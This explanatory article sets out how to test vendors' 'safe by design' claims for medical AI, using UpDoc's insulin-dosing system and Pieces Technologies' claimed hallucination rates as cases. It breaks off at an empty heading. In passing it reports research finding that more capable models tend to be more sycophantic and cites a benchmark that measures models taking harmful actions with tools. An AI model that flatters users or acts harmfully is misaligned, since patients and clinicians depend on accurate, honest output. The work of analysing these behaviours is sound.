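# How to judge vendors' claims that a medical AI system is safe by architecture

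## Architecture claims and who judges them

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) to hospitals defend its safety in two ways. They can cite results, such as good test performance or a year of use without known harm. They can also make an architecture claim, which is a claim that some kind of harm cannot happen because of how the system's parts fit together.

These claims matter most for products that contain a language model, an AI model trained to produce text. Nobody can specify in advance everything such a model will write. Vendors therefore add deterministic components (software that follows written rules and gives the same output for the same input), other models that check the main one's work, or a clinician who has the final say. A hospital that believes the arrangement works may test the product less, assign fewer staff to monitor it, or let it interact with patients sooner.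 It therefore matters whether the claim is true, and whether anyone outside the company could find out if it weren't.

Vendors are likely to tell a hospital executive, in some form, that their product is safe by design, that the AI cannot prescribe, and that it is not an agent.

The phrase "safe by design" doesn't specify which harms the design prevents. Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust*, a sales page for AI that talks with patients, uses the heading "Safe by architecture" above a description of a large main model and specialised models that check its work in real time. This gives readers a mechanism, but they still don't learn which errors the checking models catch, how many they miss, or what happens to the patient on the call when the models disagree.

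"The AI cannot prescribe" names an event, which is an improvement. But "cannot" covers very different arrangements. Software with no connection to the hospital's ordering system cannot send a prescription, whatever text it produces. Software with an instruction not to prescribe will usually comply. And neither arrangement stops a chatbot from telling a patient to take a double dose tonight, which plenty of doctors would call prescribing. (Hippocratic AI writes that its agents "do not" prescribe, which is a more modest verb.)

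When a vendor says its system "is not an agent", the buyer still has to work out which harm that rules out. An agent is, roughly, a system that chooses and carries out actions over several steps towards a goal. A system that only answers questions can still give wrong answers, and a hospital can connect it to other software that acts on its answers.

### Four questions

A complete architecture claim has the form "under assumptions A, mechanism M ensures that event E cannot happen for any input in set X." A weaker version limits the probability of E to a small value p, so that if A holds, P(E | x) ≤ p for every x in X. In the strict version, p is zero.

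In an invented example, a vendor states that its software will never let through an order for more than four grams of paracetamol a day. E is such an order reaching the pharmacy. M is a rule that adds up the day's doses and blocks the order when the total is too high. X is every order that staff place through the product. A includes the assumptions that the drug table lists every preparation containing paracetamol, that the units are right, and that nobody can switch the rule off. Stating the claim this way makes it easy to see how such an order could still reach the pharmacy. The drug table might be missing a new combination tablet, which would violate A, or a doctor might write the order by another route, which X doesn't cover.

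"For every x in X" is a demanding claim when p is above zero, because a test gives only an average over the cases somebody happened to include. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases with a scoring rule. In 79% of them, the main or only result was a pass-fail proportion. Benchmark makers sometimes present such proportions as probabilities of unsafe behaviour, typically without any margin of error. In one of the review's examples, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Although these refusal rates are similar, the estimated rate of unrefused requests is about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hateful content when weighted by how often each kind of request appears in a collection of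 real chats. A value of p therefore means little unless the vendor also states what X is and how often its members occur.

Four questions follow, and they apply to any architecture claim:

1. What does the claim rule out?
2. By what mechanism?
3. On what assumptions, including assumptions about the inputs?
4. Who checked it, and which version did they check?

The question about versions arises because M is a particular piece of software and vendors replace software, not because of the logical form. An outside expert's finding about the March release may not hold for the September release if the vendor has changed the underlying model in between. The question about assumptions often concerns people. Having a clinician review every output protects patients only if the clinician notices the bad ones. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when the available information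 shows it is wrong, makes that doubtful.

A substantive claim answers the first three questions and comes with evidence that an outsider can check. A rhetorical claim is worded like a guarantee, but either no observation could refute it or no outsider can check it. A substantive claim is useful because it can turn out to be false. A product can be excellent even if the vendor's claim about it is rhetorical.

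Most sales language falls somewhere in between. Altera Digital Health's *Trust but verify* (2026), a blog post by a vendor of health-records software, states, "When something must be guaranteed, determinism provides that guarantee." The post also assigns specific jobs to fixed rules, such as rejecting invalid drug codes, enforcing units, catching out-of-range vital signs and confirming patient identifiers, so the event and the mechanism are fairly clear. But it leaves out the assumptions, which matter because a range check will pass a wrong number that lies within the range. The rule guarantees only that the number is plausible. The post also gives no version and names no outside checker.

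Altera Digital Health also promises that an unsure AI will flag the issue for a clinician instead of guessing. Earlier in the same post, the company says that language models invent output partly because they have no built-in check on their own certainty. Both statements can be true if some other component detects the uncertainty, but the company doesn't name one.

A claim might answer all four questions well and still leave out most of the danger. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a medical safety benchmark from real consultations between doctors and specialists: 100 cases, 1,000 variants of them, and specialist-led ratings of 4,249 possible actions. In results revised in July 2026, they report on 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following the advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9%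 to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a necessary test that the AI failed to recommend. A mechanism that blocks prescribing does nothing about those. (Doing nothing at all carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, worse than every system they tested, so the comparison with no advice favours the AI.)

### What buyers, regulators and auditors can see

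Three parties outside the company can ask the four questions. They differ in what information they receive and what they can require of the company.

| | Normally sees | Can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital buyer | Demonstrations, sales documents, published studies, sometimes a trial on its own cases | Nothing by law beyond what the contract grants |
| Device regulator | The technical file that the maker submits | Further documents before sale; inspection, correction or recall afterwards |
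| Auditor | Whatever the client or the contract opens up, which may include code and logs | Nothing alone, though it can refuse to sign |

Buyers usually start with the vendor's demonstration. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* lists stronger options, including clinical scenarios written by the hospital, usability tests and test deployments on site. All of these methods show how the system behaves on some inputs, but not the mechanism behind that behavior. A demonstration on cases the vendor chose is poor evidence that an event cannot happen.

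For anything deeper, the hospital needs a contract. *Responsible AI by Design* (Rudzicz, 2025), a university lecture on buying AI, lists terms to ask for: a sandbox for testing, access to logs, independent audits, notice of major changes and the right to go back to an earlier version. Public buyers in the European Union can start from model clauses for AI contracts. The hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs, but that is also when it knows least about the product.

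ONC, the US government office for health information technology, reports that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias, but only 71% and 57% did so for all or most of their models. A University of Minnesota study led by Paige Nong found lower rates, 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, which are close to ONC's 2023 figures for hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models. Nong adds that poorer hospitals tend to buy products off the shelf, while richer ones can build and test their own. These surveys probably overstate how often hospitals test architecture claims, because they cover software that predicts things like readmission, and measuring accuracy is different from checking a mechanism.

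More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is limited. The US hospital group UPMC (2026) and the research firm KLAS surveyed 25 health-system executives. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that 92% of them said their organisations evaluate outside AI tools before deployment. These evaluations ranged from formal test protocols to small pilots.

The regulator has legal powers that the buyer lacks, but only over products that count as medical devices. Whether a product counts depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the manufacturer declares (US law says "intended use"), so a vendor's choice of words helps to decide whether a regulator looks at it. In the United States, many AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. *AI for Sale*, by Cerrato and Halamka,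 points out that this route doesn't always require clinical testing, and that similar technology doesn't guarantee similar clinical performance. It cites an analysis of more than 900 AI devices approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US device regulator. About half came with clinical performance studies, and the makers of a quarter acknowledged that they had done none. In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies do much of the outside checking. In either system, a vendor that cites its clearance as proof of an architecture claim should be able to show that the claim was in the file and that someone examined it.

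Auditors are the most likely of the three to read code and logs, and so to see the mechanism itself, but they depend on whoever gives them access. An auditor working for the vendor sees what the vendor chooses to show them, and may not be free to publish. A hospital that wants an independent assessment has to secure access in its own contract. It should ask for more than a certificate, ideally an assurance case, which is a structured argument that ties the safety claim to its evidence and states its assumptions.

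Some of the information outsiders need never reaches any of them. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) warns that vendors leave AI-specific security risks, such as training data leaks, unreported, and it recommends that contracts require disclosure. The Health AI Partnership, which advises health systems on using AI, has drawn up a standard list of what buyers should request and vendors should disclose. The list covers five domains, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework*. Such a list helps hospitals request information but doesn't oblige vendors to provide it.

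### Safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting a product or activity as safer, or as more concerned with safety, than the evidence supports. Two related terms are AI washing, which means overstating the use of AI (for instance, by selling ordinary software as machine learning), and ethics washing, which means displaying principles or advisory boards that don't change what a company does. A vendor may have reason to play up the AI to investors and play it down to a hospital's safety committee, which would rather hear that fixed rules make the decision.

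The term "safetywashing" is modeled on "greenwashing", the practice of making a business look kinder to the environment than it is. It caught on in 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk, where people worried that companies would pass off ordinary AI development as safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made the problem measurable. If a score on a "safety" benchmark rises whenever models become more capable in general, a developer can train a bigger model and advertise the result as safety progress.

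They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics, common sense and medical exam questions. Each model's capabilities score was its value on the first principal component, the weighted combination of test scores along which the models differ most. This component accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 100% when the order is identical, zero when there is no relation and -100% when one order reverses the other. A separate run on 27 base models, which lack the extra training that turns a model into a chat assistant, gave broadly similar results.

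Scores on several well-known benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which language models grade conversations by criteria meant to match human preferences, 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams correlate at 81.5%. By contrast, resistance to sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's preferred answer, had a correlation of -66.8%, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general capability.

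Benchmark scores still seem useful when an improvement comes from a more capable model rather than the architecture, because patients benefit from fewer factual mistakes either way. But a higher score alone doesn't show what caused the improvement. Suppose a vendor reports that its safety layer raised a benchmark score, but it also moved to a newer language model in the same release. The newer model may account for the whole gain. A hospital would need to see the same model's score with and without the layer before it could attribute any of the gain to the architecture.

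The 2024 figures describe models that are long out of date. The later *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models take harmful actions when given tools, and reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. That fits a pattern Ren and colleagues tentatively noticed, in which scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability but scores on tests of behaviour often don't.

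Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the correlation between a safety benchmark and a standard knowledge test can depend on which of the benchmark's metrics is used. R-Judge asks a model to say whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with the knowledge test, but the correlation fell to 0.16 when the metric counted only harmless records correctly judged harmless. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.690 on R-Judge's headline score, higher than five of the 21 real models. Three benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came top for not completing harmful tasks and bottom for recognising harmless records.

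Wang and colleagues point out that benchmarks which measure different behaviours needn't agree, so the disagreement doesn't discredit any of them. But it means a vendor with several scores can usually find a flattering one. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that benchmark scores already shape procurement guidelines, although people rarely audit what the scores measure.

### Why vague claims pay

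A commenter on *Beware safety-washing*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that marketing a virtue is always cheaper than having it. The commenter contrasted safety-washing with greenwashing, since outsiders can measure a factory's carbon emissions but have no agreed measure of whether an AI company is approaching safety the right way.

Hospitals are in a similar position. A hospital that can't tell a careful product from a careless one won't pay extra for the careful one, so a vendor that spent money on a real safety mechanism has to compete with one that spent it on marketing. Hospitals also have many products to compare. *Avoiding "shiny objects" and heeding "red flags"*, a study of hospital technology buying, counts 703 emerging technologies in 2022 that worked with the major health-records systems. It warns that the amount of information from vendors, peers and consultants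 can obscure the red flags.

A signal separates careful vendors from careless ones if it costs a careful vendor less than the contract is worth to it and a careless vendor more. The phrase "safe by design" costs both of them nothing, so it doesn't help a buyer tell them apart. Architecture diagrams and customer testimonials aren't much better. An open sandbox with full logs is more useful, because a vendor whose mechanism doesn't work risks losing the sale in front of the customer. A promise to pay if the event the vendor says its product rules out occurs is also useful, because a vendor whose claim is true expects to pay almost nothing. A commitment to repeat the outside tests after each major change also costs more to a vendor whose earlier result was luck.

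These signals have limits. A vendor risks little by offering a sandbox that no hospital uses, and hospitals that buy off the shelf are the least likely to have staff who could use it. Liability caps can make a promise to pay largely symbolic. A small company with a sound product may also be unable to afford an indemnity that a large company with a worse product could easily afford.

Vendors can fairly reply that a vague sentence on a website does not justify inferring deceit or a missing mechanism. The sentence may come from a marketing department that never spoke to the engineers, from lawyers who removed the details, or from a wish to keep the design from competitors. Ren and colleagues write that people can present capability gains as safety advances "intentionally or not". The technical file may contain a good substantive claim that the sales page omits.

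Secrecy justifies withholding less information than vendors sometimes suggest. It can be a reason to keep source code from a customer, though an auditor under a confidentiality agreement can often read the code instead. But a competitor would probably gain little from learning which event the product rules out, on which inputs, and who tested which version. A hospital can ask about these in writing without accusing the vendor of anything, and a vendor that only worded its web page badly should be able to answer.

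## UpDoc: fixed dosing rules behind a conversational AI

UpDoc is software that adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. Finding the right dose takes a series of small adjustments, known as titration. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, which can kill when severe. Doctors often make these adjustments only at appointments, which may be months apart. With UpDoc, the patient reports blood sugar readings from home by talking or typing, and the software replies with a dose that follows the clinician's plan.

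UpDoc claims that the part of its system that talks to patients doesn't decide the dose. Sharif Vakili, the primary care doctor who runs the company, says in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* that the agent is "not allowed to step outside the borders of what I've authorized". Because the product is a medical device, the FDA has published documents about it, so outsiders can check more of this claim than usual.

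### From the patient's voice to a dose

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists a web portal for clinicians, a mobile app for patients, and a cloud application with two parts, a Conversation Service (also called the UpDoc Agent) and a Clinical Service. Data appears to move through them in four steps:

1. The clinician enters a treatment plan in the portal. It covers the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose, the glucose targets, and what should happen after symptoms or very high or low readings.
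2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, by hand, by chat or by voice. A connected glucose meter or monitor can also send its readings directly.
3. The Conversation Service turns what the patient said into data and passes it on.
4. The Clinical Service applies the clinician's rule to the data, and the patient gets the instruction in the app or from the UpDoc Agent.

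Steps 3 and 4 are partly inference. The FDA writes that the cloud application computes the instructions from the clinician's parameters, but doesn't specify which service does it. The regulatory consultancy Innolitics reaches the same interpretation in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), based on the FDA documents and UpDoc's patents. In the patents, a clinical algorithm works out the dose and a conversational agent speaks it. Innolitics cautions that patents don't prove how the cleared product works.

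UpDoc's own summary, attached to its clearance letter from the FDA (2025), describes the limits on the dosing rules. By default, one adjustment can raise or lower the dose by at most 20%, though the clinician can set a different limit. Increases come 3 to 10 days apart. Decreases can happen daily, and repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

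The software computes dose = f(plan, recorded data), where f is a deterministic component. This rules out any instruction that f would not produce from the plan and the recorded data. But the patient needs f(plan, true data). The claim therefore assumes that the record matches what happened, that the plan suits the patient, and that nothing changes the instruction on its way back.

### What UpDoc announced and what the FDA wrote

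The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025, and the company announced the clearance in June 2026. In the launch release, UpDoc (2026) called its product the first cleared medical device software to use "patient-facing large language models" and "the first FDA-cleared agentic clinical AI platform". It described agents that complete tasks "autonomously" for clinicians, including adjusting medications, facilitating lab orders and coordinating with care teams. It also described a proprietary "safety architecture".

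The FDA's decision summary is much narrower. It covers insulin instructions for adults with type 2 diabetes, and the indications for use don't mention lab orders. The terms "language model" and "artificial intelligence" don't appear in the summary. Its closest references are the name "UpDoc Agent" and the phrase "voice or text-based interactions". Some of the other functions in the release may not need clearance, but then the clearance isn't evidence about them either.

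It is unclear whether the FDA regards UpDoc as a language-model device. On the day of the launch, Innolitics didn't know whether the release referred to the December clearance or a newer one. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*, a law firm's alert, links the release to the December clearance. But after the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI, the category that includes language models. The public documents don't resolve this discrepancy. The FDA may count only devices in which the generative model performs the regulated function, UpDoc may have added a language model after clearance, or the spokesperson may have been wrong.

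Innolitics notes that the FDA record gives no model, version, prompts or method of testing them. It cites a 2024 press report that UpDoc used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM. A hospital can't learn from the FDA record which language model patients would talk to today.

In the evidence section of the decision summary, the FDA entered "Not applicable" under both "Non-Clinical Performance" and "Clinical Studies", although UpDoc's own summary lists software, cybersecurity and usability tests as non-clinical testing, and the FDA discusses similar material under another heading. The reviewing office mostly handles laboratory diagnostics, so the entries may just reflect a form designed for those.

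In the usability studies, patients and clinicians showed that they could carry out the critical tasks safely. The software file contained requirements, test protocols with results, a risk analysis and security documents. The FDA treated the software as a "major level of concern", its category for software whose failure could cause death or serious injury, and found the file acceptable. But the decision summary doesn't report the number of participants or, more importantly for the architecture claim, how often the Conversation Service records something the patient didn't say.

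### Equivalence to an older calculator

The FDA could clear UpDoc without a clinical trial because the 510(k) route compares a new device with an older one, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must also show that the differences raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. A device with no suitable predicate needs another route, often De Novo, in which the FDA can set controls specific to that kind of device.

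UpDoc chose d-Nav, an insulin calculator from Hygieia. Like UpDoc, d-Nav computes the next dose for adults with type 2 diabetes from a clinician's instructions and the patient's glucose data. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists UpDoc as a "Calculator, Drug Dose", although that category falls under a regulation for calculators of lung function. According to UpDoc's summary, the two products have similar limits on dose changes, but d-Nav increases doses at most once a week, while a clinician can let UpDoc increase them every three days. UpDoc also takes symptoms into account, and its patients can speak or chat instead of typing their data on a keypad, as d-Nav patients do.

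Whether d-Nav was a good predicate depends on what counts as the device. If the device is the calculation, d-Nav is a close match, and the rules behind the conversation are a familiar kind of software. Innolitics thinks this is probably why UpDoc didn't need the De Novo route. DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) cites the Nixon Law Group's similar view that separating the language model from the decision engine seems to make validation easier.

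But if the device includes the conversation, we can learn little from d-Nav about the device's riskiest new part. Patients can mistype a number into d-Nav, but they have it on the screen in front of them. An app can mishear a spoken number, and someone talking to it while making breakfast may never look at the screen. UpDoc says in its summary that the new features "have undergone testing". The tests may well have covered such errors, but the public can't see the results.

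Clearance also differs from approval. The letter states that UpDoc is substantially equivalent to a predicate device, and it refers the company to a regulation that makes it misbranding to suggest that clearance amounts to official approval.

### Changes cleared in advance

UpDoc's clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new 510(k) submission, which saves time for software that changes often. The FDA therefore allows the version a hospital uses to differ from the one the agency reviewed.

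The FDA's decision summary refers to six categories of change but lists only five, and UpDoc's summary also gives five. UpDoc may adjust default values and clinical definitions, add insulin products, add dosing features, change the interface, and add new ways of entering data.

Some of these changes sound minor but could affect a dose. UpDoc may change the highest dose clinicians can configure, the number of glucose readings in an average, and the definition of symptoms such as those of hypoglycaemia. UpDoc and the FDA describe the new dosing features differently. UpDoc writes of expanding options "within the cleared dosing logic", while the FDA's examples include carbohydrate counting and sliding scales, which set doses by their own rules.

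The plan does require every change to keep the dosing logic deterministic and leave core clinical decisions as they are. All automated tests must pass. Data from alternative sources must match manually entered values exactly, with no errors in unit conversion.

The condition about deterministic logic is the strongest support in the public record for the architecture claim, because it prevents UpDoc from handing the calculation to a language model in later versions under this plan. But a deterministic rule can still be wrong, so the tests and the review by clinical experts have to establish that a new rule is right.

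None of the listed categories explicitly covers replacing the language model. UpDoc would need to make a new submission if a replacement could significantly affect safety, and the company itself makes the first judgement about whether that is the case. Model suppliers release new versions every few months, so hospitals should ask UpDoc how it makes that judgement.

### The Stanford trial

UpDoc's founders ran a clinical trial before they started the company. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) describes the eight-week trial, which randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes to two groups of 16. All of them needed to start or adjust a once-daily insulin. One group checked in daily with software on an Amazon smart speaker. The software asked about insulin use and morning glucose, then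 gave a dose from a protocol that the patient's clinician had chosen. The other group received ordinary care, an online log, and a speaker that only reminded them to fill in the log.

| | Voice software | Ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the best dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Patients who reached their glucose goal | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average insulin adherence, from patients' logs | 82.9% | 50.2% |
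| Average change in morning glucose | Down 45.9 mg/dL | Up 23.0 mg/dL |
| Average number of dose adjustments | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of non-severe hypoglycaemia | 11 | 10 |

These are large effects, though the 95% confidence interval for the difference in the share of participants who reached the goal runs from 21 to 91 percentage points. Participants knew which group they were in and reported most of the data themselves. Glucose got worse under ordinary care, which may exaggerate the benefit. No one in either group had severely low glucose, which is encouraging but weak evidence. If the true risk over eight weeks were 17%, a group of 16 people would still have about a 5% chance of no cases.

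The trial did not test the cleared product. The trial software ran on Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and was entirely "rules based and deterministic". Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that it was a research system and "wasn't UpDoc at that time". UpDoc was founded three months after the trial ended, according to DHInsights. UpDoc's 510(k) summary states, "No clinical testing was performed."

Other sources have blurred the difference. Oxeon's *Are Doctors Getting Replaced?*, a page by one of UpDoc's investors, describes the platform as "validated" in the trial. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026), a trade news item, claims that the trial supported the clearance, which the FDA documents don't show. UpDoc's own launch release says only that the platform "follows" the trial. Stanford's news article on the trial, *'Smart speaker'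 shows potential for better self-management of Type 2 diabetes* (Flynn, 2024), wrongly reports that patients with the software needed far fewer appointments. The trial paper gives an average of 1.3 diabetes-related visits in both groups.

The trial supports the idea behind the product. Fixed rules that adjust insulin often, within a clinician's plan, seem to work better than waiting for the next appointment. Vakili attributes the result to the greater number of adjustments. But the trial can't show that a language model collects the data reliably, because it didn't use one. The paper also doesn't report how often Alexa misheard a number.

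### "Safe by design" in device standards

Engineers who build medical devices use "safe by design" more strictly than sales pages do. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, has manufacturers consider three kinds of risk control, in this order:

1. Inherently safe design, which removes a hazard or makes the dangerous situation impossible.
2. Protective measures in the device or its manufacture, such as alarms and automatic cut-offs.
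3. Information for safety, such as warnings, and training where appropriate.

The order reflects how much each control depends on something else working. A warning fails if nobody reads it, and a cut-off fails if its sensor is wrong, but once a hazard is removed, nothing else has to work to prevent harm from it.

UpDoc has controls of all three kinds. If the language model has no way to calculate or alter a dose, the design itself removes the hazard of made-up doses. The maximum dose, the 20% limit and the lock for unknown symptoms are protective measures. The statement that people with type 1 diabetes shouldn't use the product is information for safety. A vendor that calls such a product "safe by design" is right about made-up doses but not about wrong inputs, which only the protective measures address.

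A second standard, IEC 62304, covers how manufacturers develop and maintain device software. The edition in force dates from 2006, with an amendment from 2015. A replacement may not appear until 2029, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers. The standard sorts software into classes by the harm that a failure could cause, after taking into account protections outside the software. Class C means possible death or serious injury, class B means possible lesser injury, and class A means no unacceptable risk. Higher classes require more design documents and tests. (The draft of the new edition would merge B and C, according to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025).)

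When setting a software safety class, a manufacturer must assume that the software will fail. UpDoc therefore couldn't put its Conversation Service in a lower class by arguing that the service rarely misrecognizes speech. The FDA documents don't state a class, but software that calculates insulin doses would presumably be in class C.

A manufacturer can divide a class C system into parts and give some of them a lower class, but it has to document why. One possible justification is segregation, which means separating the parts, for example by running them on different processors, so that a failure in one can't cause harm through another. Separating the Conversation Service from the Clinical Service in this way would stop a crash or a strange output in the Conversation Service from corrupting the dosing code. It wouldn't stop the Conversation Service from sending a wrong number in the correct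 format, because the Clinical Service still has to accept numbers from it.

The standard also uses the term "software of unknown provenance" for components that a manufacturer didn't develop under it, and a language model from an outside supplier would probably qualify. The manufacturer must write down what it requires of such a component. For UpDoc, that document would be worth requesting because it should state how accurately the model must capture a number.

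### Fifteen recorded as fifty

Suppose a patient takes 15 units of insulin every evening, as prescribed. The clinician's rule is to raise the dose by 20% when average morning glucose is above the target, which it is. The agent asks how much insulin the patient took, the patient says "fifteen", and the Conversation Service records 50. (The numbers are invented, and UpDoc's actual formula isn't public.)

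The next dose is the starting figure times 1.2. If the software starts from the prescribed dose, it correctly tells the patient to take 18 units. If it starts from the recorded dose, it tells the patient to take 60 units, which is four times the current dose and possibly fatal. The dosing rule works correctly in both cases, so a test that enters 50 and expects 60 would pass.

The software might also detect that 50 doesn't match the prescription, classify the patient as not following the plan, and withhold the increase. That is much safer, but the patient stays on too low a dose.

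Glucose readings are harder to protect because a wrong value can look plausible. Suppose the target range is 80 to 130 mg/dL and the last three readings were 120, 125 and 115, an average of 120. If the software transcribes "one fifteen" as 150, the average becomes about 132, and the rule raises a dose that was fine.

| Check | Insulin: 15 recorded as 50 | Glucose: 115 recorded as 150 |
|---|---|---|
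| Testing the dosing rules alone | Misses it | Misses it |
| Rejecting implausible values | Misses it, since some people take 50 units | Misses it |
| Comparing the reported dose with the prescription | Catches it | Doesn't apply |
| Maximum dose of, say, 40 units | Blocks the 60 units | Misses it |
| 20% limit, counted from the prescribed dose | Limits the next dose to 18 units | Limits the unneeded increase to 3 units |
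| 20% limit, counted from the recorded dose | Allows 60 units | Limits the unneeded increase to 3 units |
| Repeating the number to the patient | Catches it if the patient notices | Catches it if the patient notices |
| Taking the reading from a connected meter | Doesn't help, since the meter measures only glucose | Avoids the error |

UpDoc has a maximum dose, a default 20% limit and connections to glucose meters. The public documents don't specify which dose the 20% is measured from, or whether the agent repeats numbers for confirmation, though Innolitics includes confirmations in its guess at the data flow. Repeating a number aloud may not catch an error, because patients can also mistake "fifteen" for "fifty". Showing the number on the screen, or saying each digit ("one five"), would work better.

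Testing the Conversation Service itself would involve having many people with different accents say known numbers, including in noisy rooms, and comparing the service's records with those numbers. Even 1,000 readings without a mistake would be consistent with a true error rate of about 3 in 1,000, or roughly one error a year for a patient who reports daily. Results in one language may not hold in another. UpDoc's change plan allows the company to add Spanish and Mandarin to the app and its instructions. If the company also adds these languages to the speech feature, Spanish should be easier than English because "quince" (15) and "cincuenta" (50) sound less alike than "fifteen" and "fifty", but in Mandarin the two numbers use the same syllables in opposite order, "shíwǔ" (15) and "wǔshí" (50).

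The Conversation Service could also miss a symptom. If a patient mentions feeling shaky, the symptom lock protects them only if the service records that as a symptom. The agent could also misstate the Clinical Service's result, for example by saying "eighty" when the service computed 18. The app shows the current instructions, so a patient could catch that error. The documents don't make clear whether a language model words the spoken instruction or the software reads out a fixed sentence.

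### Where the guarantee ends

If the product works as the FDA documents describe, a language model can't invent a dosing formula, and the calculated dose can't exceed the clinician's maximum. This is a substantive claim about a serious hazard, and a chatbot that worked out insulin doses itself wouldn't offer comparable protection. Someone outside the company has reviewed the documents supporting the claim, and the change plan keeps both limits in place.

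The guarantee doesn't cover what the patient said, what the patient hears, or whether the clinician chose a sensible plan. Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that physicians still double-check the system because "there are always unknowns" in real use. This is reasonable, but it means some of the safety comes from people, and hospitals need to know how much. McGuireWoods advises them to define which actions the AI may take alone and which require a physician, and to document the oversight. Physicians who see only the recorded number can't tell that 150 should have been 115.

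The guarantee also applies only to this product, not to everything the company makes. In September 2026, ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, awarded UpDoc up to $9.2 million to lead development of an autonomous agent for heart failure (Pennic, 2026, *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI*). The insulin clearance is no evidence that such an agent would be safe, even if the same engineers build it and it talks to patients in the same voice.

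## Pieces Technologies: a claimed error rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that uses generative AI to summarize patients' electronic records for doctors, nurses and case managers. UpDoc could put its dose calculation into fixed rules, but nobody has a formula for a correct summary, and generative AI sometimes gets things wrong. Pieces therefore claimed that serious mistakes were extremely rare, not that they were impossible. Healthcare Dive reported that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. (A hallucination is false or misleading output from an AI model.) The two limits are equal, and press accounts don't explain how "critical" differs from "severe".

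Pieces Technologies (2024) credited its accuracy to a platform called SafeRead, which combines "highly-tuned adversarial AI" with oversight by board-certified clinicians. Adversarial AI here means a second model that looks for mistakes in the first model's output. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the system picks summaries at random, and the adversarial AI uses the medical record to flag any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries, corrects them and comments on the changes, the spokesperson said.

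Reviewing a sample of summaries can measure an error rate, but correcting the errors found in the sample can't lower the rate much. Suppose severe errors occur at rate p, the company samples a fraction f of its summaries, and the review catches a share s of the severe errors in that sample. Correcting them reduces the rate to p(1 − fs). If f is 1%, even a perfect review removes only 1% of the severe errors. The physicians' comments may help Pieces improve the software, and other checks may run on every summary, but the spokesperson's description doesn't show how the architecture would keep errors as rare as 1 in 100,000.

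The claim also became much stronger. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries for over 72,000 hospital patients within seven months. It gave a severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%", also written in the release as "<.001". The later figure, below 0.001%, is a hundred times lower. The software may have improved that much, since the chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said in 2023 that the company was on track for less than one error in a million summaries. Someone could also have added a percent sign to "<.001" by mistake, though "1 per 100,000" is unlikely to be an accident.

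Pieces gave buyers more than most vendors do. It named an event and a number, and in 2023 it said it guaranteed the low rate by contract. A guarantee like this makes a claim more credible if the customer can tell when the vendor has broken it, because a false claim would then cost the vendor money. The release doesn't specify who would count the errors or what a hospital would receive if there were too many.

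### The settlement in Texas

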